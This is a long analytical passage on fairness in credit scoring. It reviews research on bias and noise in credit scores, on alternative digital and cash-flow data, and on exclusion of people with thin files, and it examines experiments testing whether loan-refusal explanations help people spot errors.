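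Many lenders lack data on which protected groups their applicants belong to. US lenders are generally not allowed to ask about race outside mortgage lending. Chhun and colleagues found that most French banks and insurers collect little beyond sex, age and place of residence. The EU's AI Act allows the use of sensitive data to detect bias in credit scoring, under strict conditions.

### Whether lenders should correct for group differences

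Supporters of outcome testing argue that a ban on using race achieves little if a formula can infer race from phone data. The traditional test for disparate impact lets a lender defend a harmful practice by showing a business need. Tschantz notes that machine-learning models seem to pass this test easily. An unintended proxy passes almost automatically, since the model uses it only because it predicts default.

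For this reason, supporters want lenders to look for a less discriminatory model of similar accuracy and use it if they find one. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) proposes a version for US law, where the acceptable model is the one with the weakest total proxy power among the alternatives. Fagan admits the comparison is harder when two models give similar but not identical results, and suggests lawmakers could set caps as courts gain experience.

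Opponents reply that correcting for group differences is itself discrimination. If a lender sets a lower cut-off for immigrants, two applicants with the same risk get different decisions because of where they were born. European law partly supports this view, since the 2011 ruling on insurance restricts what can be used to set a price but does not require equal results for men and women. Chhun and colleagues conclude that neither French nor EU law requires lenders to equalise approval rates. In the United States, an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact, and the main bank regulators have begun to comply.

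Equal approval rates can also hurt the people they are meant to help. If the groups really do default at different rates, equalizing approvals means lending to people who can't repay. The ten extra defaulters in the French example would end up with debts and damaged credit files.

These objections are strongest against separate cut-offs, which use the applicant's group at the moment of decision. They are weaker against reweighing, which uses the group only in training and then applies the same formula to every applicant. They are weakest against removing the part of a proxy's weight that comes from its link to the group. When the invented lender cuts the weight on foreign contacts from 0.5 to 0.2, the native-born export manager benefits as much as an immigrant with the same contacts.

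If the lender ignores the immigrants' higher default rate, other borrowers will have to cover the losses. But the alternative is to charge careful borrowers for the defaults of others who share their origin, which would be illegal if the lender did it openly, by national origin.

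## What lending records show about who gains from new data and who is left out

Whether lenders should correct for differences between groups depends partly on how large those differences are among real borrowers. Several research teams have measured them by comparing people's credit scores, or their phone and shopping data, with what they later repaid. One set of records also shows what happened when a company started using such data, including whether it approved more people with little credit history.

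### One score, two opposite biases

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) compares Americans' credit scores by race, family background and home town, using one credit bureau's files linked to census forms and tax returns. The data cover more than 25 million people. Race comes from census answers, whereas most earlier researchers had guessed it from postcodes or studied only mortgage applicants.

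At age 35, 91% of people whose parents were in the poorest fifth of families had a credit score, compared with 98% of those from the richest fifth. The scores themselves differed much more, averaging 630 for the poorest group and 740 for the richest among people aged 35 to 42. Average scores also differed by about 100 points between Black and White Americans, and between people who grew up in Baltimore and those who grew up in Bergen County, New Jersey, which had the lowest and highest averages among the 100 largest counties.

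Bakker and colleagues then ran two tests for bias in the score. The first, calibration, compared how often people with the same score fell behind on their debts. Among people with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of White borrowers. At the same score, the figure was 54% for people from the poorest families and 43% for people from the richest. By this test, the score understates the risk of lending to Black borrowers and people who grew up poor.

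The second test, balance, covers only people who turned out to be good borrowers, meaning those who never fell 90 days behind in the four years. Among them, Black people had started with scores 70 points lower than White people, and people from the poorest families had scores 72 points lower than those from the richest. By this test, the score is too harsh on the same groups.

Both results can be true of the same score. In this invented example, a score rates 100 people from each of two groups as either high or low.

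| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 80 people, 8 default (10%) | 40 people, 6 default (15%) |
| Low score | 20 people, 8 default (40%) | 60 people, 30 default (50%) |
| Repayers who had a high score | 72 of 84 (86%) | 34 of 64 (53%) |

Members of group B default more often than members of group A at either score, so a lender who relies on the score underestimates group B's risk. But members of group B who repay are much more likely than members of group A who repay to have had a low score, and so to have paid more for credit or gone without.

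The calibration result suggests that better data may not help low-scoring groups. Bakker and colleagues estimate that if the score included the predictive information in race, the gap between Black and White Americans would grow from 100 points to about 130. Other data that improve the predictions could have a similar effect, even if they don't directly include race.

The score was least well calibrated for people in their twenties, whose files are short. Some of them had help from their parents, who can add a child to their credit card as an authorised user, which tends to raise the child's score. Black and Hispanic children were half as likely as White children to have had this help. Even among people with no late payment between 1997 and 2020, Black people's scores in 2012 were about 13 points lower on average than White people's.

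Differences in income, measured over more than a decade, explained only about 30% of the racial gap in repayment and about 40% of the gap by parental income. A model that uses bank data to measure income would therefore capture only part of what the score misses.

These results provide little evidence about recent immigrants. The sample includes only people with a Social Security number who appear in the 2000 or 2010 census, so anyone who arrived after 2010 is missing. The comparisons by family background also include only people whose parent claimed them as a dependant on a US tax return, which rules out most people who immigrated as adults.

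The count of people with no credit file also needs checking. In 2020, 7% of 50-year-olds had no file at this bureau, more than twice the CFPB's corrected figure of 2.7% for all adults. Bakker and colleagues found their estimates broadly consistent with the CFPB's earlier estimate of 11%, which the CFPB has since withdrawn.

### Scores that are right on average and wrong for individuals

If every immigrant's score were 30 points too low, a lender could correct it by adding 30 points. If half the scores were 30 points too low and half were 30 too high, the average would be right, but the lender couldn't correct individual scores because it wouldn't know which were too low and which were too high. The first error is bias and the second is noise. The score is s = θ + u, where θ is the applicant's true risk and u is the error. Bias is the average of u, and noise is its variance.

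Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured noise in US mortgage lending, using credit files on 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. They needed repayment outcomes for both refused and approved applicants, so as a stand-in they checked whether each applicant fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line within two years of applying. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on file, and among approved applicants this measure was closely related to mortgage default.

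They then calculated the AUC within each group. A uniform bias would not affect this measure, because it would leave the ranking of applicants unchanged. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

Blattner and Nelson tested whether the model was causing the gap, since lenders are not allowed to use race to predict default and minority borrowers are a small share of the people on whom scoring companies train their models. They built their own models from 364,979 applications, using up to 219 facts from each credit file. Giving each group its own model did little to close the gap, and neither did reweighting the data so that both groups counted equally.

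Differences in credit files explained more of the gap between minority applicants and others. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Thin files, past defaults and little variety in loan types together accounted for about half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary bureaus often lack, did not reduce it.

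The best argument for alternative data is that even a more advanced model can't recover information that was never in an applicant's credit file. This suggests that applicants with thin files would benefit more from new data about them than from a better model.

Noise particularly hurts good applicants, because a sensible lender that distrusts a score moves its estimate towards the average for similar applicants. Blattner and Nelson describe this with a weighted average that weights each piece of information by its precision (the inverse of its noise). Suppose the average applicant scores 620, the cut-off is 680, and a woman's own record suggests a score of 720. If her file is long, the lender might give her record a weight of 80%, estimate her score at 700 and approve her. If her file is thin and the weight is 50%, the estimate is 670 and the lender refuses her.

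She has done nothing wrong in either case. In the second, the lender refuses her because it knows too little about her, although everything it knows is good. "Insufficient credit history" is an accurate reason, and a letter that listed her two most negative characteristics instead would mislead her.

Blattner and Nelson also simulated mortgage decisions and estimated that equally precise scores would remove up to half of the gap in approval rates. This figure is less certain than the AUC comparison because they assumed that risk follows a bell curve and left out how lenders set interest rates. They also inferred race from names and addresses. Everyone in their data had a credit file, so the study excludes the credit invisible.

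### Digital traces at a German furniture shop

The best-known test of new data comes from an online furniture shop in Germany. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, analysed 270,399 orders from October 2015 to December 2016. The shop delivers first and gives customers 14 days to pay, so each order is in effect a small loan, averaging about €320. A default means the shop passed the debt to a collection agency, usually after three and a half months.

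The shop recorded ten facts that any website can collect when someone visits or registers. The table gives default rates for some of them. The unscored customers, who placed 15,580 of the orders, had too little credit history for the main bureau to score.

| | Scored customers | Unscored customers |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 0.94% | 2.49% |
| Ordered on a desktop computer | 0.74% | 2.16% |
| Ordered on a mobile phone | 2.14% | 6.21% |
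| Apple mobile system (iOS) | 1.07% | 2.35% |
| Android | 1.79% | 4.80% |
| Ordered between midnight and 6 a.m. | 1.97% | 3.52% |
| Own name in email address | 0.82% | 1.92% |
| No name in email address | 1.24% | 3.93% |
| Typed name or address in lower case | 2.14% | 6.45% |
| Mistyped email address | 5.09% | 12.24% |

The ten traces predicted default slightly better than the bureau's score, with an AUC of 0.696 compared with 0.683. Using both raised the AUC to 0.736. The traces did at least as well among customers without a bureau score, with an AUC of 0.722.

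Some of this reflects income, since Apple devices and paid email services cost money. But a model without those traces still reached 0.67, using details such as the time of day and how customers typed. Berg and colleagues suggest that these details reflect character, though they had no financial data on the customers to check this.

Good prediction did not lead to more approvals for unscored customers. Berg and colleagues compared the six weeks before the shop started using digital traces, on 19 October 2015, with the six weeks after. The figures below are for orders above €1,100 and for customers of whom a second, more basic bureau had no record.

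| | Allowed to pay later, before | After | Default rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest third of scores | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Middle third | 85.2% | 87.7% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Lowest third | 31.6% | 27.5% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| Unscored | 10.1% | 9.6% | 11.7% | 6.4% |

The shop approved about one in ten unscored customers both before and after it began using the new data. It chose them better afterward, so its losses fell by almost half. Roughly as many unscored people lost access to credit as gained it.

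Berg and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is with no credit at all, because the shop told them that it could not have sustained a default rate of 11.7%. That is plausible, but it rests on the company's own account of what it would have done. They also point out that the shop had previously judged unscored customers by their neighbourhood, and consider digital traces less discriminatory. The change would help a customer in a poor district who has a good computer, but it might not help one who has an old Android phone.

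These particular traces are out of date, since a Yahoo address or an order from a phone meant something different in 2016 than it does today. Customers who know about the traces can also easily change some of them, for example by typing a capital letter, without becoming any better able to pay.

### Short histories at a Chinese lender

In *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied 343,976 personal loans that a large Chinese online lender made between May and September 2017. About 22% defaulted. They compared a conventional model that used bank and card data, the same type of model with phone and shopping data added, and the lender's own machine-learning score.

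The new data raised the AUC from 0.594 to 0.607, and the lender's score raised it further to 0.639. The second increase is hard to interpret because the lender had trained its score on more data than the researchers used for their models. All three models performed worse after November 2017, when the Chinese authorities tightened lending rules and defaults rose, but the lender's score declined least.

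The lender's score had its biggest advantage among people who had recently opened their bank account, which is encouraging for newcomers, but all three models were least accurate for these people. Machine learning reduced the disadvantage of a short history but didn't remove it. Every borrower in the data had a bank card and had already passed the lender's test, so the results don't extend to people who have no card or haven't passed the test.

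More flexible models may also benefit some groups more than others. Gambacorta and colleagues cite an analysis of US mortgages in which machine learning lowered predicted risk for about 65% of White and Asian borrowers but only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

Bank transactions are more clearly relevant to repayment than typing habits, since they show whether someone has money left at the end of the month. In 2019 FinRegLab published an analysis of records supplied by six US non-bank lenders. It found that cash-flow measures predicted repayment about as well as traditional credit scores, and that each added information the other lacked. The records left out refused applicants, as lending records usually do. Cash-flow data could help the engineer from Bangalore within a few months of her first US salary payment, but not someone who is paid in cash.

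### What lenders have reported more recently

Claims made since 2025 are larger but have less evidence behind them. Affirm says its new model approves people with no FICO score, and Plaid claims a 25% improvement in prediction. Neither company provided before-and-after default and approval rates with its claim, as Berg and colleagues did.

The broadest recent survey of the industry is *Cracking the Credit Code* (2026), from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. Singhal and ElShazly mapped 448 firms that score borrowers with alternative data and interviewed more than 30 specialists. Transaction records were the most common input, and few firms had automated the whole process. Most of the firms operated in Europe and North America, although the greatest need is elsewhere.

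Singhal and ElShazly conclude that these models can meaningfully expand women's access to credit. They report that Kaleidofin, an Indian company, has arranged over seven million loans, largely to women, and that the African lender Eshandi has made nearly a million loans to women. Eshandi's women borrowers had slightly higher scores than men and were more likely to get another loan. In a survey of more than 3,000 customers of Vexi, a Mexican card company, women had higher average credit limits than men after several years.

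These numbers come from the lenders, and the IFC has an interest in the success of the industry it finances. The numbers also lack a comparison. A million loans may have reached far fewer than a million women, because the same customer can borrow every month, and some of the women may have had other sources of credit. Vexi's figures for long-standing customers leave out those who defaulted or closed their accounts.

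Women who get loans may also repay more reliably than men because the lender holds women to a higher standard, or because only very confident women apply. The lender would then be refusing or discouraging women who are as safe as men it accepts. To test this, a researcher would have to compare men and women who were only just approved.

Only 12% of the firms in the review mentioned women in their public material, and Singhal and ElShazly describe the gains for women as largely incidental. They also say that women and informal workers remain underrepresented among borrowers.

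### People who leave few digital traces

The German shop's customers had all ordered furniture online, and the Chinese lender's borrowers had all given it access to their phone data. Such records can't show how the same methods would work for digitally excluded people.

The World Bank figures given earlier imply that about 770 million adults, or 59% of those without a financial account, could not use a lending app on a phone of their own. Women in poorer countries are less likely than men to own a smartphone. In richer countries, people who are still offline tend to be older, poorer or disabled. Smartphone ownership also overstates access to these loans, because a phone is little use for borrowing without a data connection, an online account and some confidence in using both.

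People can be left out simply because they have no data. Eshandi automatically approves very small loans when a score based on mobile-money records exceeds 0.9. A market trader who deals only in cash has no such records, so she can't score above 0.9, however reliable she is. This follows from how the system works, but nobody has counted the people it affects.

Other people have some data, but so little that a model rates them as risky. In the Chinese records, each extra phone call a day was associated with about 4% lower odds of default, and each extra month since opening a bank account with about 1.2% lower odds. Someone with a brand-new account would therefore have about 36% higher odds of default than an otherwise identical borrower whose account was 26 months old, the average. These estimates come from the researchers' own model because the lender's formula is secret.

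The correlations are real, but they describe people who use phones and bank cards routinely. Among them, making few calls may be a sign of isolation or unemployment, but it is not for a widow who visits her neighbours on foot. A model trained on these people's records will still penalise her for making few calls, and the records include too few people like her to reveal the mistake.

The typing errors in the German data raise a similar problem. A customer may mistype an email address while rushing or attempting fraud, but also because of poor eyesight, a tremor or an unfamiliar alphabet. Berg and colleagues had no information on disability, so they could not tell these causes apart. About 95% of the scored customers who made this mistake paid their bill.

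None of these researchers measured the problem of shared phones. In many households a wife uses her husband's handset, or several relatives share one. The records then combine several people's calls and payments under the name of whoever registered the phone. A wife's application may suffer because her husband gambles, and he benefits if she keeps the mobile-money account in credit. An explanation based on such data could be faithful to the model but describe the behaviour of someone other than the applicant.

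Lenders may also take a refusal to share data as a bad sign, though the German records offer some evidence against this. In 14% of scored customers' orders, the browser was set to ask websites not to track the user, which hid the device, the operating system and how the customer had reached the shop. These customers defaulted at a rate of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Unscored customers who used the setting also did no worse than other unscored customers.

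But that setting applied to every website and had nothing to do with credit. When a lender asks directly for bank records, applicants with something to hide have a reason to refuse. Suppose 10% of all applicants would default, and 90% of applicants share their records and have a default rate of 9%. Those who don't share must then have a default rate of 19%. Some of them are concealing overdrafts, while others value their privacy or have no online banking. A lender that judges them only by their group's average treats them all as about twice as risky as the applicants who share.

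As more people agree to share their records, those who don't become a smaller and possibly riskier group, so the penalty for not sharing can grow. A lender could reduce it by accepting paper statements. The lender should also tell a refused applicant that the missing records counted against her, since supplying them may be the easiest change she can make.

The way a lender delivers explanations can exclude people even when its scoring doesn't. If a pensioner asks her grandson to apply for her on his phone, the explanation would go to his inbox. An app may present the reasons as a chart that a blind applicant's screen reader can't interpret. In Kenya, borrowers with basic phones use text menus that show fewer than 200 characters at a time, enough for a reason code but not for a counterfactual with several figures. These are inferences from how the products work, and lending records don't show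 how many people fail to receive or read an explanation.

### Refused applicants and people who never apply

Refused applicants leave a large gap in the records. The German shop let about 10% of unscored customers in the second table pay later, and 6.4% of those who did so defaulted. Without assumptions about the other 90%, whom the shop turned away, the default rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 0.6% to 91%.

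Blattner and Nelson narrowed the range in two ways. First, they used the stand-in described above, the refused applicant's record on other loans. Second, they used the Community Reinvestment Act, a US law under which regulators examine how well banks serve their local communities. Banks lend more freely just before an examination, so some of their borrowers at that time are people they would otherwise have narrowly refused. These borrowers' repayment records show how safe the marginal applicants were. If they default no more often than the average borrower, the bank has learned very little from its screening.

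Neither method works well for someone with no history. A credit-invisible applicant has no car loan to use as a stand-in, and an applicant far below the cut-off will be refused whether or not an examination is due. The random approvals suggested earlier would not reach applicants far below the cut-off either, because they are only for those who just miss it.

People who never apply are even harder to study, because they leave no application to count. Suppose 1,000 native-born residents and 1,000 immigrants want a loan from a lender that works only through an app. The app requires a domestic bank login, so only 900 of the native-born residents and 450 of the immigrants can apply. The lender approves 60% of applicants in each group. Its adverse impact ratio is therefore 1.0, which indicates no disparity in approval rates, but 540 native-born residents and only 270 immigrants get a loan.

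Credit files give a partial view of unmet demand because they record applications that did not result in credit. Bakker and colleagues found that Black Americans aged 25 had an average of 2.2 recent credit inquiries on file, compared with 1.7 for White Americans, but later held much less debt. This suggests lenders were turning them down. Inquiry counts miss people who never apply because they expect a refusal, and Singhal and ElShazly report that women are less likely than men to apply for credit.

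The researchers also had no record of the reasons lenders gave. If a woman with a thin file applied for a mortgage in March and had no mortgage by December, their data would show that, but not whether a letter told her why, or whether she then built up a credit history, tried another lender or gave up.

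## Experiments on whether explanations help people judge loan decisions

Lending records leave out the reasons that refused applicants received, so researchers write their own explanations and test them on volunteers. Most of these experiments run online and use invented applicants. In the largest experiment, people who learned more about how the lender reached its decision felt better informed but noticed fewer of its mistakes.

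An explanation can succeed in several ways, and researchers often treat them as one. Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan because of a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. She may like the explanation because it is clear, or trust the lender more after reading it. She may understand the rule well enough to say what the lender would have decided without the debt. Or she may notice that the debt isn't hers. Only noticing the error can get her the loan, and liking the explanation or trusting the lender could harm her if it stops her from checking.

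### The FCA experiment

The largest experiment comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

Each participant judged five credit card applications in random order, imagining that each application was their own. They read the applicant's financial details, which they had to treat as true, and then a message from the lender with its decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know. They knew that the lender's algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for each correct answer.

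The algorithm was a small decision tree fitted to real credit files to predict missed payments over the next 12 months. It could use six facts: debts sent to collectors, late payments, the share of credit already paid off, the share of the credit limit in use, income, and total card limit. For four of the five applicants, it used only one or two of them.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation throughout, chosen at random:

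- The data overview listed all six facts, where each came from and the average for past applicants. It didn't say which facts the algorithm had used.
- The feature list gave only the facts the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application.
- The combined version added averages and sources to the feature list.
- The combined version with the rule also stated the rule itself, for example that the algorithm rejects anyone with a debt sent to collectors in the past two years.

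Two of the five decisions were correct. The lender accepted someone who earned £40,000 and had a clean record, and refused someone with four debts in collection who was using 96% of their card limit. The other three were wrongful refusals, each with a different planted error:

- Wrong input data: the explanation listed a debt in collection, but the applicant's details showed none.
- Reliance on one fact: the applicant did have one debt in collection, but earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of their card limit. The algorithm looked at nothing except the debt.
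- An ignored fact: the applicant had one late payment and was using 80% of their card limit, but earned £280,000. The algorithm ignored the income.

The table shows how often people who saw the data overview judged each decision correctly, and how many percentage points higher or lower the results were for people who saw the other explanations. The last two rows come from survey questions.

| | Data overview | Feature list | Combined | Combined with rule |
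|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong input data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Reliance on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Ignored fact | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| "I had enough information" | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Confident to disagree | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Nearly everyone recognised that the two correct decisions were correct, whichever explanation they read. The explanations made a difference when the algorithm's logic was at fault. Half of the people who saw the data overview challenged the refusal of the applicant who earned £280,000, compared with fewer than a third of those who saw the rule.

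The overall score counts all five decisions equally, so it depends on the mix of errors the researchers chose. On these figures, the feature list would score higher than the data overview if wrong data caused more than about four times as many bad refusals as faulty logic did.

### Challenging a refusal for the right reason

The lender warned in its message that it would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason, so participants who challenged a decision also picked a reason from a list. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives the share of participants who picked the right reason among those who were right to challenge.

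Many people challenged the refusal based on the false debt without noticing that the debt was false. Among those who challenged it, 69% of people who saw the data overview said that the lender had entered their information incorrectly, compared with 78% to 80% of those who saw the other explanations. Among those who challenged the refusal based on ignored income, 61% of people who saw the data overview identified the error, compared with 41% to 45% of those who saw the other explanations.

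Multiplying these shares by the shares who challenged gives a stricter measure, the share of people who both objected and said why. For the false debt, this was about 64% of people with the data overview and 76% of those with the feature list. For the ignored income, it was 31% and 16%.

The feature list's 2-point advantage on wrong data therefore becomes about 12 points. For a refusal letter, that advantage may matter more than the overall score, because an applicant can get a false entry corrected but has little power to change the lender's algorithm. An auditor with thousands of decisions is also better placed than an applicant to find a fault in the algorithm.

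Few people in any group said the error was that the algorithm relied on a single fact. Most said instead that it had ignored something important, which is nearly the same complaint.

### Why more detail might make people less critical

One of Belton and colleagues' two hypotheses is that errors are easier to see when there is less to read. In the false debt case, the feature list had only one row, which was wrong, while the data overview had six. This would explain why the feature list helped with wrong data. They cite a 2021 experiment in which extra information made it harder for people to detect a model's mistakes.

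The other hypothesis is that people who can see the algorithm's logic check whether the lender followed it rather than whether it makes sense. The refusal would then have looked correct to them because the rule was to reject anyone with a debt in collection, and the applicant had one.

The best evidence for this comes from comparing the two combined versions, which differed only in whether they included the rule. Adding the rule cut the share of people who challenged the refusal based on one debt from 71% to 59%, and the share for the ignored income from 36% to 31%. Even for the false debt, the share fell slightly, from 95% to 93%.

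The gap between the data overview and the other explanations is harder to interpret because the data overview contained two clues that the others lacked. It showed the £280,000 income beside the £43,166 average for past applicants. The other explanations left income out because the algorithm hadn't used it, so participants had to notice that it was missing. The data overview also included a warning that the algorithm did not always consider everything in the table, which nearly gave away the answer. These clues could account for much of the 11-point difference between the data overview and the feature list, even if the data overview didn't make people think more critically.

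It is also debatable whether the refusals were wrong. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if it differed from their prediction of whether the applicant would miss payments. A participant might reasonably think that someone who earns £280,000, has paid late and is using most of a £2,000 credit limit is a poor risk. The random assignment still shows that the explanations made people less likely to object, but this is worse judgement only if the researchers were right about the applicant.

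### Feeling informed and being informed

People who saw the rule made the most mistakes, but in the survey they were the most likely to say they had enough information (78%, compared with 62% of those who saw the data overview).

The result on confidence is less contradictory than it seems, because the question measured people's willingness to object, which can rise even as they find fewer things to object to. People were asked how confident they would feel about disagreeing with a decision "if you thought it was wrong".

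The researchers also tested understanding with three questions about a correct refusal. The three explanations that ranked the facts helped more people identify the change most likely to get the applicant accepted (about 84%, up from 67%), which is useful for someone who plans to reapply.

The other two questions are less informative. Only 46% of people with the data overview knew that the algorithm flagged risky applications for a human to review, and the share was 12 percentage points lower among those who saw the rule. But the rule ended with an instruction to reject the application, so people who took it literally would have got this question wrong. The third question asked how one of the facts affected the decision. The main paper says this fact was debts in collection, but the question in the FCA's annex is about income.

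### No group without an explanation

Everyone in the experiment received some kind of explanation. Belton and colleagues did not include a group without one because they thought they would learn little from asking people to judge a decision with no information about how the lender had made it. The experiment therefore shows that some explanations did better than others, but not that any did better than no explanation.

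A group given no explanation would have been more useful than the researchers suggest. The profile showed participants the applicant's income, debts and card use, so they could have judged two of the three wrongful refusals without an explanation, though they could not have found the false debt in the third. If people with no explanation had challenged the refusal of the £280,000 earner more often than people with the feature list did, the list would have been making people's judgements worse.

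### Earlier experiments on fairness

Earlier researchers mostly asked people whether a decision seemed fair. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) wrote short scenarios in which an automated system refused a loan or a promotion, froze a bank account, or denied a driver the cheapest car insurance. They explained each decision in one of four ways: the influence of each input, the changes that would have reversed the outcome, one similar past case, or statistics about people of the same age, sex or occupation.

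In the main online study, 325 people each saw one kind of explanation, or none, for 12 cases. The kind of explanation made little difference to how fair they found the decisions. In a second study, 65 people saw the same loan and insurance cases explained in all four ways, and the differences were clear. They found decisions least fair when the explanation was a comparison with a past case, most consistently when compared with explanations that stated what would have to change for a different outcome.

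The study of 325 people is closer to real life, because a refused applicant normally gets one letter from one lender. Its results suggest that lenders need not worry much that people will find analogous-profile matching unfair. Someone who applies to several lenders and compares their letters might react more like the 65 participants.

The researchers also interviewed 19 people, and some explained what they disliked. One said that a past employee's poor performance might have had causes that didn't apply to the person in the story. Another complained, "I don't know how many previous customers they're basing it on." Giving totals for all similar borrowers, as suggested earlier, would address that objection.

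The interviewee who mentioned the past employee did approve of refusing a £5,000 loan, because the explanation also included what would have changed the result, either £2,000 more income or a smaller loan.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, ran a similar test with 160 American online workers, using the model described earlier that predicts whether defendants will reoffend rather than a loan model. Each participant rated the fairness of six predictions on a seven-point scale. Those who saw comparisons with past cases gave slightly lower ratings than those who saw general descriptions of the model or its data, but the differences were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06 and 0.08). This is weak support for the researchers' claim that people generally see such comparisons as less fair.

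A low fairness rating can also be correct. The experiment included cases in which changing only the defendant's race would have changed the prediction. Participants rated these as less fair than the others, and the gap was largest when they were told outright that a defendant of another race would have got a different result. In this experiment, an explanation that lowered people's opinion of the model helped them recognise unfair predictions.

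But it worked only for people who already objected to using race. The third of participants who considered race an acceptable or neutral factor didn't rate the biased model as less fair than a corrected one. This is discouraging for detecting proxy discrimination, because an applicant who reads that her phone's language setting counted against her will object only if she suspects what the setting is a proxy for.

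### Trust after a refusal

In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) tested explanations of loan refusals on 397 people. One group learned only that the lender had refused the application. A second also saw the facts the model had used, a third saw those facts ranked by importance, and a fourth saw the ranking and three changes that would each have led to approval. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5.

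| | Adequate information | Trustworthy system |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| Facts used | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Facts ranked by importance | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Ranking and counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 |

The full explanation raised the rating for information by nearly a point and the rating for trust by half a point. No single addition had a statistically significant effect on trust. The comparison with the bare refusal is also confounded, because the people who received it did not learn that a computer had made the decision.

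Participants' comments help explain why trust rose less. Some people objected as soon as they saw that the model's inputs included gender and marital status. Several of them were reassured to learn that gender ranked last in importance. Others were puzzled that the lender suggested changing the length of the loan, which ranked near the bottom.

The researchers used a model without obvious faults, so the experiment can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. As they point out, a good explanation of an untrustworthy system should leave people better informed and less trusting. If an explanation raises trust regardless of the system's quality, it is just persuading people.

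The participants also differed from most people whom lenders refuse. Their average age was under 26 and nearly half were students. Many may have had little credit history themselves, but the researchers did not ask.

### Counterfactuals and conversations since 2025

Recent experiments on counterfactual explanations mostly ask people which ones they prefer. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reviews several user studies and finds that people generally consider counterfactuals easier to act on than lists of important factors, especially after a refusal. But a counterfactual that doesn't suit someone's circumstances, such as "open a credit account two years ago" for a newcomer, may be worse than a list of factors. The review also cites evidence that letting people rule out certain changes helps them more than letting them rank changes by priority.

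*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) measured how much each of 41 people minded changing each feature, then showed them pairs of suggestions for rejected applications. In each pair, one suggestion was the smallest change by a standard formula, and the other was the smallest when features were weighted by how much that person minded changing them. Participants picked the suggestion they preferred.

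*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tests a related kind of explanation, which describes what would *not* have changed the decision. For example, the lender would have refused the applicant even if she had asked for a smaller loan. Participants compared a bare statement of this kind with one that also named a second, less obvious factor behind the result. For refusals, they chose the fuller version 80% of the time. The FCA's participants also liked more detail, so this preference is weak evidence that the fuller version would help anyone find a mistake.

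Some studies ask people to rate how understandable an explanation is. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) does this with examples that include German credit data. But people can rate an explanation as understandable and still understand it poorly. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that people judging loan applications understood counterfactuals less well than feature-based explanations, although a few participants praised counterfactuals as helpful and easy to read.

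An applicant could also ask the lender's software her own questions. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2022) reports an early test, with just over 60 people, of explanations for a credit-approval system and a heart-disease predictor. In that test, explanations that answered more of people's questions, including ones they hadn't asked, were more effective than a fixed page of information.

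He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, ran a much larger test, with 306 people acting as lenders. Participants first judged each application alone and could then change their minds after seeing the AI's advice. Some explored the reasons for the advice through a dashboard and others through a chat. Chat users understood the AI somewhat better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much. Adding a language model to the chat increased this over-reliance.

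The researchers suggest that interactive explanations give people an illusion of understanding. This fits the FCA's finding that people felt better informed but noticed less. Language models have improved greatly since the experiment. A newer one would probably answer questions more accurately but also be more persuasive, so over-reliance might not decrease.

Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, reports a much bigger effect: trust was rated 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation and 4.22 with an interactive one. But only 15 people took part, about four for each kind of explanation, so the result is close to worthless as evidence.

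### Which study measured what

The table lists the main outcomes of these experiments. Ratings of fairness, satisfaction and sufficiency count as liking, because they record an opinion.

| | Liking | Trust | Understanding | Catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binns and colleagues | Fairness ratings | – | Self-rated | – |
| Dodge and colleagues (not loans) | Fairness ratings | – | – | Indirectly, through lower ratings of biased cases |
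| Schoeffer and colleagues | Adequacy of information | Ratings | – | – |
| Belton and colleagues | Helpful, sufficient | – | Three test questions | Accepting or challenging decisions |
| He and colleagues | – | Yes | Yes | Reliance on advice, as lenders |
| Sunny | Ratings | Ratings | – | – |
| *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* | Choice between two | – | – | – |
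| *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* | Choice between two | – | – | – |
| *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* | Ratings | – | Self-rated | – |

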